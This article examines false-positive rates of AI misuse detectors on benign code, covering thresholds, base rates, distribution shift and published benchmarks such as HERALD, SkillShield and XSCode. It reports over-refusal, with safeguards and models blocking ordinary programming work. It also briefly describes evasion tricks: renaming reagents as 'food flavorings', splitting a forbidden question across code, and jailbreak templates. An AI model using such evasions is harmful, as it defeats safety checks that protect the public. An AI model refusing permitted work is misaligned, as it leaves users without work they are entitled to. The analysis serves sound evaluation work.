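# False positives of misuse classifiers on benign code, inside and outside the training distribution

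## False positives, thresholds and distribution shift

A misuse classifier, or detector, labels a prompt, a model's output, a file or a whole working session as malicious or benign. Companies that offer large language models (AI systems that write text and code) use detectors to keep the models from helping people build malware or break into other people's computers. A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items it flags. This rate can vary greatly with the source of the items. A detector that flags almost nothing harmless in its developers' own test may flag much of a harmless codebase that is unlike anything in its training data.

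False positives interrupt programmers' work. In April 2026, a user of the AI code editor Cursor posted a bug report, *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), about requests to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. One request was "Change this flag from true to false", where the flag is a setting in a program. Cursor displayed an error message saying that the request violated Anthropic's usage policy. This is one user's unverified account, and the detector may have reacted to something other than the sentence the user typed, because a coding assistant usually sends the model files, earlier messages and the results of commands along with each new instruction. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page about later models, that its checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results.

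A false positive rate (FPR) counts all flags on benign requests equally, but their consequences differ between companies and between detectors. In the simplest case, the request is blocked and the user gets an error instead of an answer. For cybersecurity flags on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic uses a fallback, handing the request to a less capable model (Opus 4.8), showing a notice, and leaving the conversation on that model until the user switches back. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may suspend a customer's access to the model while it reviews the activity. The suspension can affect the whole organisation if the customer has not given each end user a separate identifier. Other flags may only delay an answer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an extra automated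 check that may cause such a delay, with a notice that does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation.

### Kinds of detector

A guard model is a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It reads the user's prompt, the main model's answer, or both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic that reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look innocent alone. For example, attackers had told a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Other attackers scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a small program and asked the model to analyse the code. That attack looks like a request for code review, which helps explain why a detector can flag ordinary code review.

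A prompted language model is a general-purpose model given a text and an instruction to judge it. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, did little more than ask several such models to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a prompted model gives a verdict without a score, so the operator can adjust its verdicts only by rewording the instruction.

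A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, rather than the text itself. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. A cascade first runs a detector that needs little compute, often a probe, and then sends only the uncertain cases to a detector that needs more.

A static code scanner searches source code for patterns without running it. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that go rogue in the middle of a task, includes a pattern-based guard of roughly this type. The guard caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. A language model used as a judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. The benchmark covers misbehaving agents, not users asking for malware, so these numbers do not carry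 over to commercial code scanners, but they give a sense of how badly a detector can do when it matches patterns and ignores context.

All of these sit outside the model that answers the user. That model can also decline requests itself, because it was trained to refuse certain ones. The false refusal rate is the share of benign requests that the model itself declines. It differs from a detector's FPR, though the user may see much the same thing in both cases. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, describes both refusals and detectors. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and also runs classifiers that route suspicious traffic to a weaker model, GPT-5.2.

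False positives are harder to count when the detector is a prompted language model that refuses to give a verdict. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well models screen genetic sequences for hazards, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the benign ones. A tester can drop the refusals or count them as alarms, and the two conventions produced true-positive rates an order of magnitude apart. Counting refusals as alarms would also raise the measured false-positive rate, although the model never classified those benign sequences as dangerous.

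### The rates, and the threshold behind them

Every item in a labelled test falls into one of four groups: malicious and flagged (true positive), malicious and missed (false negative), benign and flagged (false positive), or benign and passed (true negative). The usual rates are different ratios of these counts.

- Recall = true positives ÷ all malicious items.
- FPR = false positives ÷ all benign items. The true-negative rate is one minus the FPR.
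- Precision = true positives ÷ all flagged items.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) only changes the names, using "false alarm rate" for the FPR and "miss rate" for one minus recall. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream monitors of AI agents fell on safe runs, and calls this a high false-positive rate. But the denominator is alarms, so the figure is one minus precision. The FPR can't be calculated from the share of wrong alarms alone, since a monitor with half its alarms wrong could have an FPR of 50% or 0.1%.

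Companies often publish a flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that a detector flags. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% on Anthropic's production traffic for their final system, which is meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A flag rate includes both true and false positives, since live traffic is unlabeled. If nearly all traffic is benign, though, the FPR on that traffic is at most about the flag rate, because false positives cannot outnumber flags.

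Most detectors other than prompted language models produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which the detector flags an item. Raising the threshold lowers both the FPR and the recall, so choosing it means deciding how many false positives to accept in order to catch more misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its model Claude Fable 5, states that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, and that it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. Some of the false positives on that model therefore result from the chosen setting and would occur even if the classifiers worked exactly as intended.

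Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by using the AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a detector scores a random malicious item above a random benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Rare attacks

A detector with a low FPR can still produce mostly false alarms, because benign requests far outnumber malicious ones. If 1,000 out of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, a detector with 90% recall catches 900 of them. At an FPR of 0.5%, it also flags 4,995 benign requests, so its precision is about 15%. At an FPR of 5%, it flags 49,950 benign requests and its precision drops to about 2%. The FPR would have to be about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct.

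In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and a malicious share m, precision is rm ÷ (rm + f(1 − m)). With recall still at 90%, the formula gives:

| Malicious share of requests | Precision at an FPR of 0.5% | Precision at an FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 94% | 61% |
| 1% | 65% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 2% |

The share of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8% as the malicious share of queries in real deployments, but acknowledges that this is only the closest available proxy for its target quantity. *StepShield* calculates that about 60% of its language-model judge's alerts would be correct if 8.1% of runs were rogue, a share it treats as realistic. If 1 run in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% of the same judge's alerts would be correct. For a coding assistant used mainly for ordinary work, 8% seems far too high, but the true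 share is hard for outsiders to know.

A detector with a fairly high AUC can still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for a related problem, AI agents that an outsider has turned against their users. One detector had an AUC of 0.879. With attacks at 2% of the traffic and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With attacks at 0.1% of the traffic, its calculated precision was 0.4%.

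### What counts as one item

An FPR also depends on what is counted. If a scanner flags one harmless file in a repository of 2,000, its FPR per file is 0.05%, but the repository is still flagged. Some studies count prompts, others count tool outputs (the text that comes back when an AI agent runs a command or opens a web page), and others count complete sessions. In deployment the unit can be larger still, as when OpenAI moves from blocking a request to suspending a user or an organisation.

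For programmers the session is often the natural unit, since an agent at work on one task may go through dozens of checks. If each check on benign material has a probability p of a false flag, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false flag in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each check has a 0.5% chance of a false positive and the checks are independent, a session with 50 checks has about a 22% chance of at least one false positive, and a session with 200 checks has about a 63% chance. Even a low false positive rate per check can therefore interrupt a large share of long sessions.

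The checks in a coding session are probably not independent, because they see the same repository, the same vocabulary and often the same text. Anthropic warns that a user who switches back after a fallback may trigger the safeguards again if the original request is still in the conversation. Suppose that the detector never flags the code in 90% of sessions and flags the code in the other 10% at a rate of 5% per check. The average is still 0.5% per check, but about 92% of the sessions in the second group contain a false flag. That is about 9% of all sessions, compared with 22% if the checks were independent. In the extreme case, where one flag in a session means that all 50 checks flag, only 0.5% of sessions contain a false flag. Positive correlation therefore lowers the share of sessions with any false flag but concentrates the flags on particular projects and people, so the 22% figure overstates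 the risk for the typical user and badly understates it for someone whose codebase resembles an attack.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Developers usually hold back part of their data for testing. An in-distribution test uses held-back items from the same sources as the training data. An external test uses items from a source that was not used for training or for choosing the threshold. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing turns a fixed collection of datasets into several external tests by leaving out each dataset in turn. External tests, unlike in-distribution tests, involve distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a detector and the data it is run on. People use the term for at least three kinds of difference, which affect the FPR in different ways.

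In one kind of distribution shift, the detector meets text or code unlike its training data, while the definition of misuse stays the same. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for screening AI agents' actions before they take effect, gives an example. Its test used 50 legitimate actions from normal development work, such as writing files and running builds, and the strictest configuration blocked 18 of them. A classifier trained on examples of prompt injection (text with hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) accounted for 14 of the 18. It labelled ordinary file writes, file deletions, emails and web requests as injections with the maximum confidence of 1.00, so raising the threshold would not have helped. The default configuration sent those types of action to a second evaluator instead, and the system blocked none of the 50.

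Vocabulary often causes this kind of failure. *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety monitoring for agents on long tasks, attributes most of its false positives to heuristics that confuse security-sensitive words such as "webshell" with violations. A webshell is a script that gives an intruder remote control of a web server, and a program for finding and removing webshells will use the word throughout its source code. Prompt length also matters. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalise poorly to long ones.

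**The proportion of malicious requests can change** while the benign and malicious requests themselves look the same as before. For example, a company might move a detector from a free public coding service, where 1 request in 100 is malicious, to an internal tool for its own engineers, where 1 in 100,000 is. If only the proportion changes, recall and FPR stay the same but precision falls. With a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.5%, it drops from about 65% to about 0.2%. An engineer reviewing the alerts would conclude that the detector had broken, although it treats each request as it did before.

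The rule a classifier enforces can change, so that the same request moves from permitted to forbidden or back. In its description of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding as benign and exploit development as high-risk. It treats a search for vulnerabilities as low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaws, and as high-risk otherwise. As those models improve, a request to scan a given program can move from high-risk to low-risk, and a test set with last year's labels will then score the detector against an outdated rule. The rule may also depend on who asks, since Anthropic gives verified security professionals access to classifiers that block less.

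Whether a flag is a false positive depends on the policy the classifier is meant to enforce, so a change in the classifier's instructions must be distinguished from a change in policy. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on a personal blog, Vaughan (2026) claims that a July 2026 update to OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI changed the prompt of its safety classifier, which then treated ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. This account is unconfirmed. If it is correct, the flags were false positives, because the instructions changed but the policy did not. If OpenAI had decided to forbid such uploads, the same flags would have been correct.

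Low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, is particularly hard to score. Anthropic expects to allow many such requests but blocks a large fraction of them as part of its safety margin. With the same detector and threshold, a tester who labels these requests benign will report a much higher false positive rate than one who leaves them out.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

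Developers set a threshold by running the detector on benign items and choosing the score that only a chosen fraction of them exceed. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, calibrated an early version of their system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. This guarantees the rate only on WildChat and on data with the same distribution of scores, and source code may have a different distribution.

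An idealised example shows how the FPR at a fixed threshold can rise sharply while the AUC stays high. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and malicious scores follow the same distribution with mean 4. A threshold of 2.58 gives an FPR of 0.5%, a recall of about 92% and an AUC of 0.998. If a codebase full of networking and security terms raises every benign and malicious score by 1, the AUC is still 0.998 because the ranking of the items doesn't change. However, the FPR at the old threshold rises more than elevenfold, to 5.8%. If the new vocabulary raises only the benign scores, the FPR is again 5.8% and the AUC falls only slightly, to 0.983.

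A new threshold of 3.58 would completely fix the first case. Reporting AUC and FPR together is useful in practice because a detector with a high AUC but a bad FPR may need only recalibration. But recalibration requires a labelled sample of the new population, and a company whose customers bring thousands of different codebases has no single population to calibrate on. Recall can also fall short of its target. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, a detector with a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks caught 68.2% in the test.

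The FPR can change even when the detector's scores don't, because it also depends on the mix of benign traffic. Some of that traffic consists of borderline benign prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble an attack in wording or technique. (Researchers call them hard negatives when they use them to train or test a detector.) Suppose a detector flags 0.2% of ordinary programming requests and 10% of legitimate security work. If security work makes up 2% of the benign traffic, the overall FPR is 0.4%. At a security firm where it makes up 30%, the FPR is 3.1%.

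Published rates also depend on which harmless inputs are counted. Mariaccia and colleagues measure the FPR in their benchmark on harmless questions asked directly. They exclude harmless questions inside jailbreak templates, the standard wrappers people use to get around a model's safeguards, because they judged those too ambiguous. In a companion post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, they write that most of the specialised products they tested flag anything in such a template, even a recipe for hot chocolate. The published FPR of 0.6% for one product, Prompt Guard, is accurate for the direct questions but would be a poor guide to its FPR on other inputs.

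### What zero false positives proves

Tests on benign code are often small, and a detector sometimes gets through one without a single false flag. Take 0 flags on 164 benign items. The observed FPR is 0%, but a detector with a true FPR of 1% would also produce a clean result about one time in five. To find the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, one looks for the highest FPR f that would still give no flags with a probability of 2.5%. Solving (1 − f)^164 = 0.025 gives f ≈ 2.2%. (A one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% on the upper end, gives 1.8%, close to the rule of thumb 3 ÷ n.)

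In the base-rate example, a rate of 2.2% would mean about 22,000 false flags in a million requests and a precision of roughly 4%. One flag among the 164 would give an observed rate of 0.6% and an interval from about 0.02% to 3.4%, so a detector with one flag on such a test is statistically indistinguishable from a detector with none. In *Parallax*, the configuration with 0 of 50 flagged has an upper bound of 7.1%, and the one with 18 of 50 has an interval of about 23% to 51%, so the sample is large enough to show a real difference between them. A tester needs about 740 benign items without a flag to push the upper bound below 0.5%, and about 3,700 to push it below 0.1%.

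Error bars in published tables do not always reflect the uncertainty that remains when a test finds no false positives. Mariaccia and colleagues list an FPR of 0.0% ± 0.0% for a product named LLM Guard. Some common formulas give a margin of error of zero when the count is zero. Their data contain 330 plain benign prompts, and if LLM Guard was tested once on each, the upper bound on its FPR is about 1.1%.

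The bound also assumes that the test items are a random sample from the population of interest. Zero false positives on 164 short programming exercises therefore limits the FPR only for similar exercises, not for device drivers, deployment scripts or the source code of a password manager.

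## Tests on the training distribution and on ordinary programming tasks

Developers usually measure a detector's false positive rate on held-out data from the set they collected for training, or on a public coding benchmark, where they count every flag as a false positive. Both methods take little work because someone else has usually labelled the data already.

### Held-back items

*False Sense of Security* (2025), a critique of probes for malicious prompts, describes a common in-distribution test in which researchers combine one benign dataset with one malicious dataset and reserve 20% of the mixture for testing. A benign item might come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", and a malicious item might be a blunt request for help with a crime. Earlier studies found near-perfect accuracy on such tests. According to the critique,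 these results can make a detector look more robust than it is.

If every benign prompt comes from one source and every malicious prompt from another, a detector can separate the two classes by any consistent difference between the sources, such as length, punctuation or tone. A detector that has learned this difference will also do well on the held-back items, because they differ in the same way. Its FPR then measures how well it recognises its own benign source. If that source contained no code, the FPR is little guide to how often the detector will flag benign code.

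The choice of threshold can make the result even less informative. One protocol in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets the threshold for a chosen FPR on a 10% split of the benign data and then freezes it, which is good practice because the threshold can't be tuned to the test items. But if the remaining benign items come from the same distribution, an FPR close to the chosen rate mostly confirms that the split was random.

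### Coding benchmarks as benign sets

HumanEval consists of 164 short Python tasks. Each gives a function's name and a docstring, a brief description of what the function should do, and the model must write the body. Unit tests then check the code. One task is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) has nearly 1,000 similar tasks, each with a brief description and three test cases. One of them is to find the elements that two lists share.

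SWE-Bench Pro is much closer to professional work. Each task describes a bug or missing feature in an existing repository, and an AI agent must edit the repository until the tests pass. The public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks.

Researchers built all three benchmarks to measure how well models program. To measure a detector's FPR, a tester runs the detector on only the task descriptions, not the solutions or unit tests. The tester treats every task as benign because the tasks are ordinary programming work.

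### HERALD and the set it calls "Codex"

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports the cleanest published result on code. It introduces HERALD, a probe built from the activations of every layer of a language model. For each layer, HERALD uses the direction that best separates the activations of harmful training prompts from those of safe ones. Given a new prompt, it measures how strongly the activations at the last token point in that direction at each layer. These values tend to rise steadily through the network for harmful prompts and to stay flat or fluctuate for benign ones. HERALD condenses them into seven numbers, such as the final value and the layer at which the signal first becomes strong. A tiny neural network turns these numbers into a score, and HERALD flags the prompt if the score is at least 0.5.

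Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix, a general safety dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, mostly in English. They ran it on seven benign sets with four underlying models. The table gives FPRs calculated from the true-negative rates they report.

| Benign set | Content | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | everyday instructions | 5.3% | 6.1% | 2.9% | 4.6% |
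| TruthfulQA | questions that invite common misconceptions | 2.2% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| MT-Bench | conversational questions | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| BBH | hard reasoning problems | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| MMLU | exam questions | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| GSM8k | school mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Codex" | code | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The true-negative rate on "Codex" is 100% for all four models, compared with 93.9% to 97.1% on Alpaca. Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that HERALD cleanly distinguishes code and mathematics from harmful content and state that it flags fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts overall. That figure is an equally weighted average of the seven sets, so it would be a poor forecast for a service whose users mostly type Alpaca-style instructions.

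Mohammad and Bayazıt never define "Codex", cite a source for it or give its size. It is probably HumanEval, which OpenAI introduced in its 2021 paper on its Codex model. This is a fairly safe inference from how other papers use the name. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction-tuned models, renamed HumanEval "Codex-Eval" to avoid confusion with evaluation by humans. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) used the same name in a test suite that also contained MMLU, GSM8k, BBH and TruthfulQA, all of which are in HERALD's list. *CommonIT* (2024) also calls HumanEval "Codex-Eval" and gives its size as 164 items. However, *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) lists the same seven set names as HERALD and describes "Codex" only as a collection of code-related instructions.

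If "Codex" is HumanEval, each 0% means 0 flags on 164 prompts, and the upper bound on the false positive rate is the 2.2% calculated earlier. The four 0% results together don't lower this bound much, because they come from four versions of the detector run on the same 164 prompts. They give some evidence about the effect of changing the underlying model, but they don't test the detector on any more code.

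The pattern across the sets also suggests a less favorable explanation than Mohammad and Bayazıt's. HERALD's false positives are concentrated in Alpaca and TruthfulQA, whose plain-language requests and questions look most like the prompts in a safety dataset. A function signature with a docstring resembles neither the harmful nor the harmless prompts in such a dataset, so it may not trigger the signal. The experiment cannot show whether this is the explanation or HERALD really distinguishes harmful code from harmless code, because the "Codex" set contains no harmful code. Some Alpaca prompts may also deserve a flag, since the set was not built as a safety test.

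Mohammad and Bayazıt do not report an in-distribution FPR for HERALD. On the WildGuardMix test data, they give only the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and lies between 84.9 and 87.9 out of 100. An F1 score in this range could result from many false positives or from many missed attacks, but it does show that HERALD makes a fair number of errors on data like its training data, while it makes none on "Codex". An external test can be much easier than an in-distribution test, and in that case a good external result is not evidence that the detector generalises well.

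Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained their detector on WildGuardMix and found false positives on about 1% of benign prompts. Because it shares training data with HERALD and its benign sets have the same names, the agreement between the two is weak evidence of how either would behave on other code.

### SkillShield: refusals caused by security instructions

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benign test than HumanEval. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, used it to test a defence that contains no detector. SkillShield is a block of security instructions, at most 10,000 characters long, that the operator adds to a coding agent's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every request). Among other things, it tells the model to refuse harmful requests outright. Wu and colleagues call the share of benign tasks refused a false-positive rate, but it is a false refusal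 rate, and the added text causes the refusals.

They generated the instructions in two ways. For the proactive version, they used a language model to extract concrete warning signs, such as a particular deletion command or the path of a password file, from known attacks. For the reactive version, they used it to derive general principles from records of sessions in which an undefended agent had complied with an attack. One such principle might be that a claim of administrator authorisation can be a manipulation.

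Wu and colleagues sent the 731 task descriptions to six models, each in a single call, and counted only refusals on safety grounds, not malformed commands or complaints about missing files. With proactive instructions, the six models' average refusal rate was between 0.11% and 0.14%, depending on how many types of attack the instructions covered. The highest rate for a single model was 0.68%, or about 5 of the 731 tasks.

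Reactive instructions led to more refusals of benign tasks in some settings. Those written for groups of related attacks had the highest average refusal rate, 1.49%. In the worst case, Qwen3-Coder-Next refused 16.3% of the benign tasks, about 119 of them, when its instructions covered one group of attacks. With proactive instructions for the same group, it refused 0.27%, or two tasks. Wu and colleagues explain that proactive rules usually name command patterns that don't occur in benign tasks, whereas reactive principles describe broader signals that benign tasks can share.

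This explanation is plausible. The model, the tasks, the group of attacks and the length limit were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how Wu and colleagues generated the text. The difference also shows that a benign benchmark can expose a badly drawn rule if its tasks are varied enough to trigger it. The reactive group instructions added very little security over the proactive ones. Averaged over six models, attacks succeeded 35.4% of the time with the reactive instructions and 36.2% with the proactive ones, and excluding a single model reverses that order.

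The same experiment included two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, and neither caused a safety refusal on any of the 731 benign tasks. This puts the upper bound on each guard's FPR at about 0.5%. Agents without any defence refused 11.5% of requests to run harmful code. Llama Guard 3 raised that share to 46.2%, so it showed some ability to tell attacks from benign tasks. With Prompt Guard 2 the share was 11.1%. That guard hardly reacted to plainly worded code requests of any kind, so its lack of false positives is little evidence that it can tell the two apart.

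All of these rates apply to task descriptions alone, without the files and command output that an agent would also read. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often agents completed benign tasks with the defence in place.

### A detector judged on purpose-built data

Some developers write their own benign set because no existing one fits the problem. In *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect prompts that lead a model to write insecure code, such as a login routine with a missing permission check. They wrote 800 items by hand, each pairing an instruction with a Python skeleton that has a marked gap for the model to fill.

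Half of the 800 items are malicious. Of these, 200 concern logins, permissions and sessions (the AuthSec set) and 200 concern cloud services, infrastructure and network protocols (InfraCloud). The 400 benign items are split evenly between the same two areas. A detector therefore can't succeed by learning that prompts about passwords are malicious, which is the most obvious shortcut in a test that mixes two unrelated datasets.

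The detector, CodeSIFT, classifies batches of prompts rather than single prompts. The model under test writes 25 answers to each prompt, and CodeSIFT estimates how much the model's parameters would have to change to fit each answer as a new training example. Answers unlike anything in the training data should require a larger change. CodeSIFT averages the estimates for each prompt, then uses Welch's t-test to compare the batch with a benign reference set. If the batch average is significantly higher, CodeSIFT flags the whole batch.

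On AuthSec, the AUC was between about 0.6 and 0.85 at the smallest share of malicious prompts tested, and close to 1 once 40% to 50% of the batch was malicious. On InfraCloud, it peaked between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the model. These values measure how well CodeSIFT ranks contaminated batches above clean ones, so they are not comparable with an AUC for individual prompts. A batch that is 40% malicious is also much easier to detect than one malicious request in a thousand.

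When Quinzan and colleagues set the test to raise false alarms on 1% of clean batches, it did so on about 1%, as the theory predicts, and the match held up to a setting of 9%. However, the clean batches and the reference set came from the same handwritten pool. A t-test that compares two samples from one distribution should have the chosen error rate, so the result shows that the test works as designed but doesn't show that the rate would hold on code from other sources.

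The guarantee could fail even for a harmless codebase that is only slightly unusual. Suppose its prompts score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average than the reference set. By a rough calculation, a test with a nominal FPR of 1% would flag about 42% of batches from this codebase if the batch and the reference set each had 100 prompts, and about 75% if each had 200. The rate rises because more data makes the test better at detecting any difference, including harmless ones.

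### Paired rates on benign code

Measuring how much a detector's FPR changes outside its training distribution requires two rates for the same detector at the same threshold, one on held-out benign items from that distribution and one on benign code from outside it. None of the systems above has both rates available.

| System | Rate on data like its own | Rate on outside benign code |
|---|---|---|
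| HERALD | F1 only, no FPR | 0% on "Codex", four models |
| CodeSIFT | about 1% of clean batches at a 1% setting | not tested |
| Llama Guard 3, as tested by Wu and colleagues | not measured | 0% of 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks |
| SkillShield, proactive (refusals) | no benign training data | 0.11–0.14% of 731 tasks |
| SkillShield, reactive, by attack group (refusals) | no benign training data | 1.49% on average, 16.3% in the worst case |

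The rows also count different things (prompts, batches, refusals), so comparing figures within a column would be misleading. Scanners for agent skills (instruction files that extend what an agent can do) have a similar gap. The scanner in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) flagged none of 270 benign skills, but these came from the same purpose-built benchmark as the malicious ones and were built to contain no malicious behaviour.

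### Why a low rate on textbook tasks is weak evidence

A high FPR on HumanEval would show that a detector is useless to programmers, because it would be flagging exercises about lists of numbers. A low FPR is much less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a poor detector, one that often flags legitimate security code, would get through HumanEval without a flag 90% of the time, and a good one 99% of the time. A clean result would then multiply the odds that the detector is good by only 1.1, while any flag would divide them by 10. This asymmetry arises whenever the test leaves out the kind of code that a poor detector wrongly flags.

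HumanEval and MBPP tasks are about strings, lists and arithmetic, and hardly mention credentials, network scans or exploits. A detector that reacts to security vocabulary, like the heuristics in *TRACE* that erred on "webshell", would have almost nothing to react to. *SkillGate* (2026) reports the same failure in two static scanners, which match security-related words in benign documentation. SWE-Bench Pro is more varied, but its 731 public tasks come from only 11 repositories. If false positives cluster by project, the benchmark is closer to a sample of 11 codebases than to one of 731 independent tasks, and the bound of 0.5% is too optimistic for an unfamiliar codebase.

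The inputs are also short. A HumanEval prompt fits on half a screen, whereas a coding agent may send a detector many files at once. Length affects HERALD's performance, as it did for the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested. When Mohammad and Bayazıt appended harmless text to jailbreak prompts, HERALD's F1 fell from 86.3 to 85.0 with 50 extra tokens (word fragments) and to 81.5 with 200. They were testing whether an attacker could hide a request and did not measure the effect on benign prompts. Still, a probe that reads only the last token of a 30,000-token session is being used in conditions far from those in which it was tested.

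Finally, public benchmarks may have leaked into the training data. HumanEval has been online since 2021, and many copies of its tasks exist. If a guard model's developers included them as harmless examples, a test meant to be external is partly in-distribution. The model underlying a probe may also have memorised the tasks during its own training. It is unclear how much this leakage lowers the FPR.

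HERALD's results on jailbreaks give some idea of how much a classifier's score can depend on overlap between the test and training data. HERALD was trained on WildGuardMix, which shares a source of prompts with WildJailbreak, one of the test sets. Mohammad and Bayazıt therefore selected 412 test prompts that shared little wording with the training data and used attack strategies absent from it. On these prompts, the F1 of the OLMo2 version fell from 98.4 to 95.7. A tester could filter a benign coding set in the same way.

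CodeSIFT would probably produce far fewer false positives on familiar code, because its score is meant to be low for answers that resemble the model's training data. Benchmark solutions that the model has memorised should therefore score exceptionally low. The risk of false positives is higher for harmless code that the model has never seen, such as a company's private framework or an obscure hardware driver, and public benchmarks contain very little such code.

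## Tests on benign requests that resemble attacks

Ordinary coding benchmarks contain almost none of the vocabulary that misleads detectors, so some researchers have written sets of borderline benign prompts that are full of it, such as a request for a script that lists the open ports on an office network. Because these prompts superficially resemble misuse, they tend to score closer to the threshold than a task about sorting a list, and more of them are wrongly flagged.

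The two sets described below cover code and security. Their results are false refusal rates because they come from tests of language models, not separate detectors. A tester could run a detector on the same prompts.

### CyberSecEval 2

The older set belongs to a suite of security tests from Meta. The first version of the suite included 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and a model could get a perfect score on them by refusing every question about security. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) added benign prompts in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* after they noticed that training a model to reject unsafe prompts could also make it reject harmless ones. The new prompts cover cyberdefence and related subjects, and may look malicious to a model but show no malicious intent. Bhatt and colleagues do not describe how they wrote the prompts or who checked that they were benign.

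The results date from spring 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Several models refused fewer than 15% of the benign borderline prompts, while CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. CodeLlama-70B came close to the best models on the attack requests, so a test of attacks alone would have made it look like one of the safer choices. The borderline prompts showed that it refused most security questions, harmful or benign. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness is small, because many models complied with the borderline requests and still rejected most of the attacks.

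### XSCode

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the 750-prompt CyberSecEval 2 set and built a second set called XSCode. The paper's training method, also called PurpCode, teaches a coding model to reason through security rules before it answers, and it produced the model PurpCode-32B.

XSCode began as about 5,000 candidate prompts generated around security keywords from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. A prompt might ask for a class that uses dependency injection, an ordinary design technique that shares a word with SQL injection, a common attack. A language model then filtered out prompts that sounded unnatural or expressed a preference for secure or insecure code. Six graduate students picked the final 589 prompts from more than 3,000 candidates, which took 24 person-hours, or less than half a minute per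 candidate.

The XSCode and CyberSecEval 2 prompts test for different mistakes. XSCode prompts are short programming tasks that contain an alarming word. The CyberSecEval 2 prompts are longer and ask for scripts that someone could mistake for attack tools, so a model has to judge the technique as well as the vocabulary.

Liu and colleagues also changed the scoring. They used a language model to identify refusals because they consider it more accurate than the original test's method of matching patterns in the text. Their results are not comparable with those of 2024. The table gives the share of prompts each model failed, calculated from their reported success rates.

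| Model | CyberSecEval 2 set: not properly answered | XSCode: refused or answered with insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | 12.4% |
| PurpCode-32B | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| o4-mini | 7.5% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.5% | 12.4% |

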